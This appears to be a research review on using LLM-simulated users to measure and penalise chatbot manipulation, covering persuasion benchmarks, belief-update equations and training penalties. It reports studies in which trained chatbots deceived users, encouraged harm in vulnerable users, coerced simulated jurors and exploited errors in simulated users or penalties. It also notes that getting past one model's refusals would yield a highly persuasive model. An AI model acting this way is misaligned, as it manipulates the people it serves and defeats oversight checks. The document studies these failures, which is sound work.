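Developers often use simulated users to compare chatbots, which requires only that the simulations rank the chatbots correctly. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models to check whether the tests ranked them in the same order. In seven of the tests, a language model plays the person being influenced, and they used GPT-4.1 mini for that role each time. The tasks included getting someone to eat less meat, make a donation, accept a false claim or say a secret word.

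Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, leaving out one test whose results were too unstable. Among the five most capable models, it was 0.00. The eight remaining tests gave fairly stable results when the researchers compared the two halves of each test's items, so random noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlations.

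Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. When they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose to 0.34. Some models also declined indirectly. In the false-claim test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the simulated user 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its low score on this test came from how often it declined to deceive, and someone who got around that would have a very persuasive model.

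The type of task also seems to matter. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other, compared with 0.03 for the three tests of manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive because there were so few tests. General ability explains some of the correlation among the rational persuasion tests, since more capable models tend to do better on most of them.

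Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated user left the rankings fairly similar in the two tests where the researchers tried it, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. Changing the persona had a larger effect in the meat test. GPT-4.1 mini played one person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard, and the rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. This figure is uncertain because each persona had only 40 conversations with each model, but it suggests that the most persuasive chatbot for a trusting user may not be the most persuasive for a sceptical one. The study didn't compare any of these rankings with the models' influence on people.

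### Ranking chatbots and judging one person

Simulated users are much better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot than to deciding whether a conversation manipulated the teacher. Errors about individuals largely average out over many conversations. Suppose a user model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, about the same as GPT-4o's in Shen and colleagues' study. With 200 conversations for each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

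20 × √(2/200) = 2 points

A real difference of 5 points would usually show up, but running more conversations would not remove a bias that differs between the versions, like Llama's.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users can get such comparisons right. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, instructions to manipulate roughly tripled the rate of manipulative replies to both simulated participants and people, although the rates were higher with simulated participants. TRACER's simulated customers ranked seven sales assistants almost exactly as people did. In Huang's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, like Claude Opus 5.5, pushed back too often overall, but its rates after challenges and endorsements differed by 8 points, fairly close to the 12-point difference for people.

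Each of these comparisons covers one task, and the disagreement between persuasion tests is a good reason not to generalise to other tasks. A developer could reasonably use simulated users to decide which of ten versions of the app chatbot to test on people first. Before calling the best-scoring version the least manipulative chatbot in general, the developer would need to test several tasks and several kinds of user, and check the results against people. Ranking single conversations is even harder. If shifts and predictions followed bell curves, a predictor with a correlation of 0.46 would identify which of two people had the higher signed shift only about 65% of the time.

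It is much harder to apply a threshold to one person. Suppose a predictor is as accurate as GPT-4o was, has no bias and makes errors that follow a bell curve. If it predicts that the teacher's belief rose by 15 points, there is a 40% chance that the real rise was 10 points or less, including a 23% chance that the belief fell. To be 95% sure that the rise was more than 10 points, the developer would need a predicted rise of about 43 points. But if a predictor with this correlation were well calibrated, its predictions would vary by only about 10 points around a small average. It would almost never predict a rise of 43 points, so a developer who required 95% confidence would flag almost nobody.

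That calculation covers only the belief shift. The excess shift also depends on what the teacher would have believed after a neutral conversation, which researchers cannot observe. A threshold on the average excess for a group is more realistic because researchers can check it in a randomised experiment, but the simulated users' responses must still match people's in size. Mistral Small ranked the three wordings correctly, but a threshold of 50 percentage points applied to its responses would have missed an effect that was 77 points in people.

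## Building explicit models of human belief change into simulated users

When a language model simulates a user on its own, a developer cannot directly set how easily the simulated user's beliefs change. Mistral Small, for example, responded less than half as strongly to confident wording as people did. In a hybrid simulated user, an equation updates the belief and the language model handles the words, so a developer can correct a weak response like this by adjusting the equation.

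A simulated user can keep a record of its beliefs without having an explicit model of how they change. In *Mind2Dialogue*, the simulated user has a structured record of beliefs, values, emotions and intentions that lasts across several sessions, but the language model itself rewrites the record after each message. Developers of a hybrid can tell or train the language model to follow the belief-change equation, or have a separate program calculate the result.

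### Four rules for changing a belief

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took four main rules from economics and cognitive science. They all start from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Let L be the number of times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds of the claim by L:

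new odds = old odds × L

Affine distortion pulls the Bayesian answer B towards a reference belief r:

new belief = χr + (1 − χ)B

If r is the person's old belief, this rule describes conservatism, and a χ of 0.5 means the person moves half as far as the evidence warrants.

Motivated updating describes someone who wants to be accurate but also wants to hold on to a favoured belief. Cheng and colleagues use the same formula with the old belief as r, but χ now depends on how much the evidence asks of the person. For evidence in favour of the claim,

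χ = a((B − r) / B)ᶜ, up to a maximum of 1

where a and c are constants. The further the person would have to move, the more they hold back.

Grether's model, named after the economist David Grether, puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

new odds = (old odds)^α × L^β

A person underreacts to evidence if β is below 1 and overreacts if β is above 1. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they already believed.

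Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.30, or odds of 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 0.63. Under halfway conservatism, the person moves only half the distance from 0.30 to 0.63, to 0.47. Grether's model with α = 1 and β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by √4 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.46.

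| Rule | After evidence 4 times likelier | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Halfway conservatism | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Motivated updating (a = c = 1) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Grether's model (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.81 |

A developer who saw one person move from 30 to 46 on a 100-point scale could not tell which of the three biases was responsible, because people can't place a slider accurately enough to separate 46 from 47. But the three rules' predictions for strong evidence range from 51 to 81, so a developer who picked the wrong rule could misjudge a more forceful conversation by 30 points. To tell the rules apart, the developer would need several observations with evidence of different strengths. The starting beliefs would also have to vary, because at 0.5 the odds are 1 and α has no effect on the next update.

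Even a well-chosen rule may need different settings for different evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked 500 people to judge probabilities from signals of 16 strengths. People underreacted to strong signals, as most earlier experiments had found, but overreacted to weak ones, and treated the very weakest as if they were twice as strong as they were. The switch came when the evidence was about 1.8 times likelier under one possibility than the other. In Grether's model, the paper's fitted formula implies a β of about 0.8 for evidence that is four times likelier and about 1.5 for evidence that is 1.1 times likelier.

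This matters for manipulation because much sales talk is weak evidence. For example, the remark that most people choose premium is very weak evidence that paid tools work better than free ones. If people overreact to such remarks as they did to weak signals in the experiment, a simulated user with β fixed at 0.5 would underestimate the remarks' effect. The experiment used abstract signals, though, and the strength of a chatbot's remark isn't known.

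### Getting a language model to follow a rule

Cheng and colleagues call their approach Equation-to-Behavior. They tested it on criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. In one trial from 1800, George Gowens was accused of tearing a banknote from Ann Griffiths's hand. Her account of the theft is evidence of guilt, but an officer's testimony that she was very drunk later that day weakens her account. In the experiments, the prosecution reveals the evidence over three rounds, and a language model playing the court states how likely guilt is and convicts or acquits.

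Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the transcripts into pieces of evidence and rated the strength of each. To check the ratings, 35 crowdworkers reviewed 435 pieces and adjusted the ratings of 229. The correlation between the adjusted and original ratings was 0.65 for the prosecution side and 0.62 for the defence side. The crowdworkers saw Gemini's ratings first, so independent ratings would probably have agreed less with Gemini's.

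In the simpler method, Equation-to-Behavior Prompting, the prompt describes the rule. Cheng and colleagues report that large models followed the rules well and small ones did not. Their main evidence is the models' conviction rates. When GPT-5 saw the strongest prosecution evidence first, it convicted in 87.0% of cases after one round of Bayesian updating and in 26.1% with halfway affine distortion. The same change of rule moved GPT-OSS-120B's conviction rate only from 93.5% to 97.5%.

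However, conviction rates are a poor test of these rules. The court's starting belief was 0.5, and moving half as far from 0.5 leaves the belief on the same side. A court that convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not would therefore give the same verdicts under both rules. The prompts set no threshold for conviction, and GPT-5's lower rate suggests that it used one above 0.5. GPT-OSS-120B might have followed the rule correctly with a lower threshold.

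The other method, Equation-to-Behavior RL, uses reinforcement learning and tests beliefs directly. The reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's stated probability and the equation's. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models on a mixture of rules, then tested them on Grether's model, affine distortion and motivated updating with more extreme parameters. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

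| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 0.170 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.280 | 0.232 |

The average reduction across the three models is 26.5%. This result is only partly a test on parameters outside the training range. Cheng and colleagues describe the test parameters that way, but going by the ranges they list, all of the test values for Grether's model and about half of the others fall inside the training range.

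The remaining errors are also large, at 17 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a total excess shift of 15 points in the app case. Some of this error may arise because the trained models interpreted the evidence differently from Gemini, since they saw only descriptions of it, without the strength ratings. Training also raised Mistral's error on motivated updating from 0.159 to 0.241, and training on Grether's model alone made all three language models worse at it.

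### Following an equation and matching people

The training target in these experiments is the output of an equation, so a perfect score would show only that the model can follow the equation. Cheng and colleagues used real verdicts to examine whether people follow it too. For each of 446 court sessions, they fitted Grether's two exponents and a conviction threshold to the recorded verdicts. They then picked ten sessions and compared prompts containing the fitted numbers with persona prompts that described the same tendencies in words.

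Five of the seven models matched more verdicts with the fitted numbers than with the persona, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, matched 80.2% with the numbers and 71.1% with the persona. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the numbers. This is only modest evidence that the equations capture something about real decisions, because the numbers were fitted to verdicts from the same sessions that the models then had to match. The comparison also leaves out the score for always guessing the more common verdict. Each session also contained many trials, which juries helped decide, so a session did not represent one person.

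A fairer test is to fit a rule to some people's beliefs and predict other people's. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, did this with 2,495 records from DEBATE, the benchmark of group discussions in which simulated groups agreed too much. In their system, one language model extracts the arguments from each message, and a separate model scores their strength s from 0 to 1. A program then adds up the logarithm of the odds:

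log odds = Σ ± ln(1 + s·g)

Arguments for the claim count as positive and arguments against it as negative. The weight g is called "uptake" for new arguments and "anchoring" for those the simulated user starts with. In the test with human records, each person's real starting opinion replaced the starting arguments.

The rule was most accurate for people whose beliefs moved in the direction of the arguments they had received. Across everyone, it improved only modestly on simpler predictions, because many people didn't change their minds or changed them for reasons that the extracted arguments didn't capture. A developer can't apply the rule only to the people it predicts best, because nobody knows in advance who will follow the arguments. The rule is also less accurate for the people a definition of manipulation is mainly concerned with, who change their minds for reasons other than the evidence.

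### Beliefs after every message

Most persuasion experiments record beliefs only before and after a conversation, so they provide little information about the effect of each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace, a platform that also asks participants for their belief after each of the chatbot's messages. They analysed 255 conversations between people in the US and GPT-5. The topics included general claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and decisions from participants' own lives. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person's rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise.

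In 84 conversations about social media, the researchers sorted people into two clusters by how their ratings changed. One cluster of 44 people moved only 4 points towards the chatbot's side on average. The other 40 moved 44 points, with a large early shift and then a partial return. The researchers set the number of clusters, so the method would have produced two from any data, and they note that the split mainly reflects how far people moved overall. Even so, a single simulated user fitted to the average shift across all 84 people, about 23 points, would represent both clusters poorly.

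Moore and colleagues then built a simulated user around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. For the social media claim, one linked belief is that algorithmic feeds shorten people's attention spans. The simulated user processes each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five separate claims. It scores each one for direction, relevance to the beliefs in the network, and use of logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
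2. A program updates the beliefs.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The program treats each claim in the message as a small piece of evidence. It calculates a force f from the claim's relevance and from how susceptible this simulated user is to its style, and a direction u from −1 to 1. A claim that supports a belief multiplies its odds by

L = 1 + f·u

and one that opposes it divides them by 1 + f·|u|. Suppose the simulated teacher's belief that paid tools work better is 0.40, and the chatbot makes an emotional appeal with a force of 0.3 and a direction of 0.8. L is 1.24, and the belief rises to 0.45. With half the force, it would rise only to 0.43. Changes then spread through the network to related beliefs.

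The researchers compared this simulated user with two others: a plain language model, and a language model whose prompt described the network but which had no program to update the network.

| | Human-likeness (0–100) | Replay error | Extra movement with a naive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-network user | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 |
| Plain simulated user | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 |
| Network in the prompt only | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 |
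| People | 80.0 | 0.1507 | not tested |

Describing the network in the prompt did not clearly improve on the plain version, so any gain from the hybrid seems to come from having a program update the beliefs.

The human-likeness score is the least informative of the three measures because it came from GPT-5.4, which read each conversation and its ratings, and not from human judges. A score of 81.3 therefore means that the belief changes looked plausible to a language model. Liu and colleagues found that people expect others to be more rational than they are, and a language model may likewise give higher scores to belief changes that are more rational than real ones.

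Replay error compares the simulated users with actual outcomes, but only for the social media claim. Each simulated user started with a real participant's beliefs and had the conversation, and the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started in the same range. The error averages the gaps in the final belief about the claim, the final related beliefs, and the changes in those related beliefs. The Bayesian-network user's error was only 0.0025 lower than the plain user's, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, although it scored more than 16 points higher on human-likeness. Moore and colleagues call this difference in error a pilot signal.

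All three simulated users had a lower error than the human reference, which measures how far people's outcomes were from those of others with similar starting beliefs. A simulated user can do well on this measure by always giving a typical result, so a lower error doesn't mean it is more humanlike than real people. The same is true of tests that ask people to spot the human.

The third measure compares how far GPT-5's arguments move simulated users' beliefs with how far a "naive" persuader moves them by only repeating that the claim is true, or that it is false. The two language-model users moved about 8 and 10 points further after the repetition than after the arguments, while the Bayesian-network user moved about 7 points less. In one case, a plain simulated user's support for government censorship of the internet stayed at 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92 after the repeated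 assertions. In a ranking of six persuaders, the naive one came second with the plain user and last with the Bayesian-network user.

A user model that responds more to repetition than to GPT-5's persuasion is unlikely to be a good guide to people, so this result is a useful warning about plain simulated users. The result is weaker evidence for the hybrid, because no participants faced the naive persuader, so nobody knows how far it would have moved them.

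### What the definition gains

An explicit belief state makes the excess shift easier to inspect. In the app case, the teacher's belief is 0.46 after the neutral facts and 0.61 after the pressure. A program could record that the remark about most people multiplied the odds by 1.3 and the talk of lost progress multiplied them by 1.4, which together account for the rise. The developer could then calculate the baseline by removing those two entries and rerunning the update with the same teacher and facts. This avoids the risk Gui and Toubia describe, that a language model simulates a different person when the treatment changes. It would still miss any effect the pressure had on what the two sides said next.

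The developer can also adjust one bias at a time. If experiments showed that the simulated teacher reacted too strongly to defaults and too weakly to guilt, separate weights could correct both errors, which no single threshold can do. The developer can also set the weights to represent more vulnerable users. Cheng and colleagues ran games in which a chatbot tries to get money from a simulated user or trick it into saying a codeword. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to users who followed Bayes' rule, so a developer who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly safe. But it often succeeded against other users, especially those who followed Grether's model.

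Ideal reasoners are also a doubtful baseline, because even a perfect Bayesian can be badly misled. This is a problem for defining the excess as the difference between what the person believes and what Bayes' rule would give after the same messages. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model in which the user states an opinion and a sycophantic chatbot replies with whichever claim best supports it. The user updates correctly but assumes that the chatbot chooses its facts impartially.

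The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of something false, which almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly. A baseline that applied Bayes' rule to the same messages, and also assumed the chatbot was impartial, would give the unwarned users an excess of zero. Like the neutral conversation, a Bayesian baseline therefore has to include the relevant facts that the chatbot left out.

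### What it costs

The language model that turns messages into numbers for the equation can bias the results. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 people discussing a fictional policy. A language model turned each speaker's belief into a message and then back into a number, and a program updated the listeners' beliefs. When the simulated people were very easily persuaded, they should all have ended up near their average starting belief of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but reached 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

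The update rule was the same each time, so the difference came from how the models wrote and read the messages. Small errors in one direction added up over 20 rounds. Researchers can see such errors in the program's records by comparing what a speaker believed with what the listeners received. When the simulated people were more stubborn, their final beliefs were close to those the theory predicted. Akbar and colleagues compared their results only with theory, not with people.

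The design of the rule can also exclude a tactic unintentionally. Belief Engine counts only the stronger of two similar arguments on the same side, so that repetition doesn't move the belief twice. This suits reasoned debate, but a simulated teacher built this way would react to ten warnings about lost progress as if there had been one. In the Bayesian-network user, an emotional appeal works only by adding force to a claim about some belief. Moore and colleagues say their simulated user doesn't aim to model many social and emotional influences, such as trust in the speaker or a threat to someone's identity. Such a model would miss guilt that makes the teacher sign up without changing any belief.

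Each topic also needs its own network. Moore and colleagues built 27, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs each, and they think doing this at scale may be impractical. One language model proposed the related beliefs and the links between them, and another estimated how a randomly selected American adult would answer questions about them. A network for the app case would need beliefs about the trial, the price, free exercises and perhaps the teacher's own willpower. An error in any link would affect every conversation that involved it.

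The last difficulty is fitting the parameters. A simulated teacher with Grether's two exponents and separate susceptibilities to logic, emotion and authority has five numbers to estimate, while a four-message conversation in PersuasionTrace gives six ratings, including one before the conversation and one after. Ratings are noisy, and asking people repeatedly may change how they respond. The developer would therefore have to estimate the numbers from groups of people. If about half of the users barely change their beliefs and the rest change them a lot, the developer would need at least two sets of numbers, and would still not know which one applied to the teacher.

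## Using a simulated user to penalise manipulation in training

A developer can put the excess shift directly into a chatbot's training reward, whichever kind of simulated user reports it. For a conversation c, the simplest manipulation penalty gives

penalised reward(c) = task reward(c) − λ · excess(c)

The weight λ sets how much task reward the developer would give up to avoid one point of excess shift. The task reward might come from sign-ups, user ratings or a language model that scores helpfulness.

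### One training step

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, one training step could go like this:

1. The chatbot writes several replies to the same conversation.
2. A scorer gives each reply a task reward.
3. The simulated user states its belief after each reply and after a baseline reply, averaged over several runs.
4. A program subtracts the penalty from each task reward.
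5. Training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In the last step, the baseline belief in the simple formula cancels out when replies are compared, because it is the same for every reply in the group. The chatbot can therefore reduce its penalty by pushing the user's belief far below the baseline. Penalising the absolute difference between the user's belief and the baseline fixes this.

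Errors in the simulated user are a harder problem. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the teacher in the app case has just said that free exercises are probably enough. Suppose also that the simulated teacher largely ignores talk of lost progress. Reply A talks about lost progress, and reply B makes a milder pitch.

| | Task reward | Real excess | Simulated excess | Penalised reward, real excess | Penalised reward, simulated excess |
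|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Reply B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Training with the simulated values makes A more likely, whereas accurate values would make B more likely. Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because A's simulated advantage over B is 1 + 4λ, which grows with λ. A's real advantage is 1 − 7λ, which is negative for any λ above one seventh.

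Before training, the same simulated user might have passed a test of how accurately it measured manipulation. If the chatbot wrote A in 1% of cases and B in the rest, the average excess would be 8.1 points in reality and 9.0 in simulation. Training then changes how often each reply appears. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard idealisation in which training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(β · d), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the training. With β = 2 and d = 3, the odds of A rise about 400-fold, and its share of replies goes from 1% to 80%. The simulated average falls to 5.8, so the developer would think that manipulation had fallen by about a third, but the real average rises by about two thirds, to 13.6.

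Training therefore favours replies whose effect the simulated user underestimates, even if those replies were originally too rare to affect a test. The learned user model in Carroll and colleagues' recommender experiment had a related weakness, as it estimated the value of an unpenalised policy at twice the true figure.

### What chatbots learn from simulated users

The best-known evidence that chatbots exploit simulated users comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations in four settings.

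| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then had a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
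| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues mixed vulnerable users with others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged harm only when talking to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this chatbot.

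The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them instead.

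This work shows that simulated users can reveal harmful incentives before real people use a chatbot, but not that a penalty based on simulated users would remove those incentives. The simulated users supplied the reward that the chatbot exploited, no real users took part, and the researchers call the smoking setup unrealistic. In the booking setup, the chatbot replaced a detectable tactic with a subtler one, which could happen under any penalty. A penalty calculated for each conversation would at least apply in the 2% of cases where the harm occurs, if simulated vulnerable users react as strongly as real ones.

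A follow-up study suggests that results in one setting may not hold in another. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 older models of up to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the settings involving advice on harmful actions and political questions (0.81 and 0.72 respectively). The researchers attribute the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the chatbot has the role of a therapist and whether it must infer a user's vulnerability from their writing. A developer who tested a penalty on a small chatbot in one setting would therefore have little basis for predicting its effect on a larger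 chatbot in another.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used the simulated belief shift as the reward. Small models played the prosecutor in trials based on the Old Bailey records, and a larger model played a juror who stated their probability of voting to convict. Against a stubborn juror who started at 0.10, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

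That line may work on a language model that has to report a number, but would probably sound odd to a human juror. A chatbot trained with a manipulation penalty could learn to do the reverse and tell the simulated user that nothing said so far should change its rating. This would lower the penalty even if the same conversation still influenced real people.

Some of what chatbots learn from simulated users works on people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained a model on simulated customers' choices between product descriptions and their stated reasons for those choices. Simulated customers then preferred the trained model's descriptions to the original model's about 55.9% of the time, and people preferred them in 56.2% of 925 choices. The share of descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the gain probably didn't come from misrepresentation. The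 close match in this one task is encouraging for using simulated users to predict sales appeal, but it doesn't show that they respond to pressure as people do.

### Penalties and simulated hindsight

The closest published test of a manipulation penalty seems to be the training experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. They penalised a simulated house seller for belief misalignment, their measure of how far a listener's beliefs move away from the truth.

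| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Its standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning on task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning on both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on the penalty only (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

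Abdulhai and colleagues' headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11, in a seller trained only to avoid the penalty. That is easier than avoiding the penalty while also trying to sell. They write that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. The runs that included the task reward are weak evidence about the trade-off between reducing deception and selling well, because even training on task reward alone left the seller worse at its task than before.

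The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to lower a penalty based on a simulated listener's beliefs. But the researchers evaluated the seller with the same measure they had used to train it, and they did not test it on human buyers. The figure of 0.11 could reflect honest selling, or it could come partly from errors in the estimates of what the buyer believed.

Wei and colleagues tested a different penalty, which subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 deceptive or coercive strategies that a language model found in the prosecutor's arguments. It cut the use of these strategies by 57% for one prosecutor and 55% for the other. The average belief shift still grew, by 27% and 26%. In training that had no penalty and used a simpler prompt, it grew by about 76% and 132%. First training the prosecutors on clean examples from a stronger model improved the trade-off between persuading and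 avoiding these strategies. Coercion fell more than distortion, perhaps because coercive language is easier to spot than a false claim about the evidence. The same language model identified strategies for the penalty and for the final evaluation, so the prosecutors may still have used some in forms that it missed.

The best evidence from human participants comes from a method that uses no penalty. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer usually rated the chatbot right after the conversation, but in the hindsight version did so only after making a choice and learning whether the product met their needs. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution.

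Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to choose a product. True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the person's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

| Outcome with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
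| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the deception. Hindsight training works because the simulated outcome depends on the product, such as the quality of a television's screen, and not on what the chatbot said about it. An excess-shift penalty lacks this protection because it depends on how the simulated user reacts to the chatbot's words.

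Hindsight is harder to apply to the mental health app, because a developer would have to simulate months of using the app and months of doing free exercises, and would need evidence about how both turn out. Hindsight also fails when the influence changes what the person values. For example, Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she no longer wanted to eat healthily, would give the assistant a good rating afterwards.

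### Does training with simulated users carry over to people?

Liang and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* varied the simulated user and kept everything else the same. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, using language-model judges to supply the reward. They then tested the assistants with 283 people doing writing tasks. The assistant trained with a model role-playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no clear improvement. The assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%.

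Training looked very successful when the assistant talked to the role-player, because its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When the same assistant talked to the simulated user trained on real messages, its score rose only from 60.9 to 72.9. The assistant trained with that simulated user scored 82.5 on the same test. Building the role-player on a larger model brought no significant gain on a benchmark of real users' requests, but a larger model did help when it learned from real messages. This suggests that developers should not expect more capable role-players to solve the problem by themselves.

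These experiments concern the quality of help. The judges didn't use the simulated users' beliefs, so the 58.1% can't show whether a manipulation penalty would carry over. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) is slightly closer to a penalty because it uses the simulated user's own assessment of each reply as the reward. Assistants trained with these simulated users met the most items on quality checklists, but the checklists didn't measure influence.

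One remedy is to train with more varied simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking" in agents that carry out tasks for a simulated customer. An agent trained with a very predictable customer earned higher rewards during training than one trained with a more random customer, but its real ability at the task got worse. *MIMESIS* reports that agents trained with its purpose-built simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role, under all nine simulated users kept out of training.

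Using a variety of simulated users helps most when they make different mistakes, but the eight models in Chen, Chen and Li's Reddit study judged persuasiveness in similar ways. A chatbot trained with all eight could still exploit an error they share. Testing the chatbot on a ninth model would not reveal that error if the ninth had it too.

### Penalising the worst case

A developer with several simulated users can average their reports or use the largest. Suppose three simulated users give reply A an excess of 5, 7 and 14 points, and reply B an excess of 9, 6 and 8. With the average and λ = 0.5, A scores 5.7 and B scores 5.2, so training still favours A. With the largest value, A scores 3.0 and B scores 4.5, so training favours B. Using the largest value gives the right answer because one of the three users reacts to lost progress almost as strongly as the real teacher.

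That protection disappears if all three simulated users underestimate the tactic's effect. Overestimating is also a problem, because one over-sensitive simulated user would set the penalty for most replies. If one of them conformed whenever a reply mentioned other people, the chatbot would learn to avoid saying truthfully that many people find breathing exercises useful. Adding more simulated users makes it more likely that one reacts to a harmful tactic, but also that one overreacts to a harmless sentence.

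### Penalising honest persuasion

Even an accurate penalty can discourage good advice, since honest arguments also change beliefs. In Wei and colleagues' trials, misrepresentation and coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger belief shifts, but logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts. A penalty on the whole shift would discourage all three. Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of the plain facts, but the penalty still covers the effect of explaining them well.

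Suppose frank pictures of diseased lungs have a task reward of 12 and an excess of 18 points over a neutral conversation, while a bland leaflet has a reward of 6 and no excess. At λ = 0.5, the pictures score 3 and the leaflet scores 6, so the chatbot learns to prefer the leaflet. The developer could exempt the first 10 points of excess, which would raise the pictures' score to 8. But the exemption would apply to every tactic, so training could produce unpenalised sales pressure with an excess just under 10 points.

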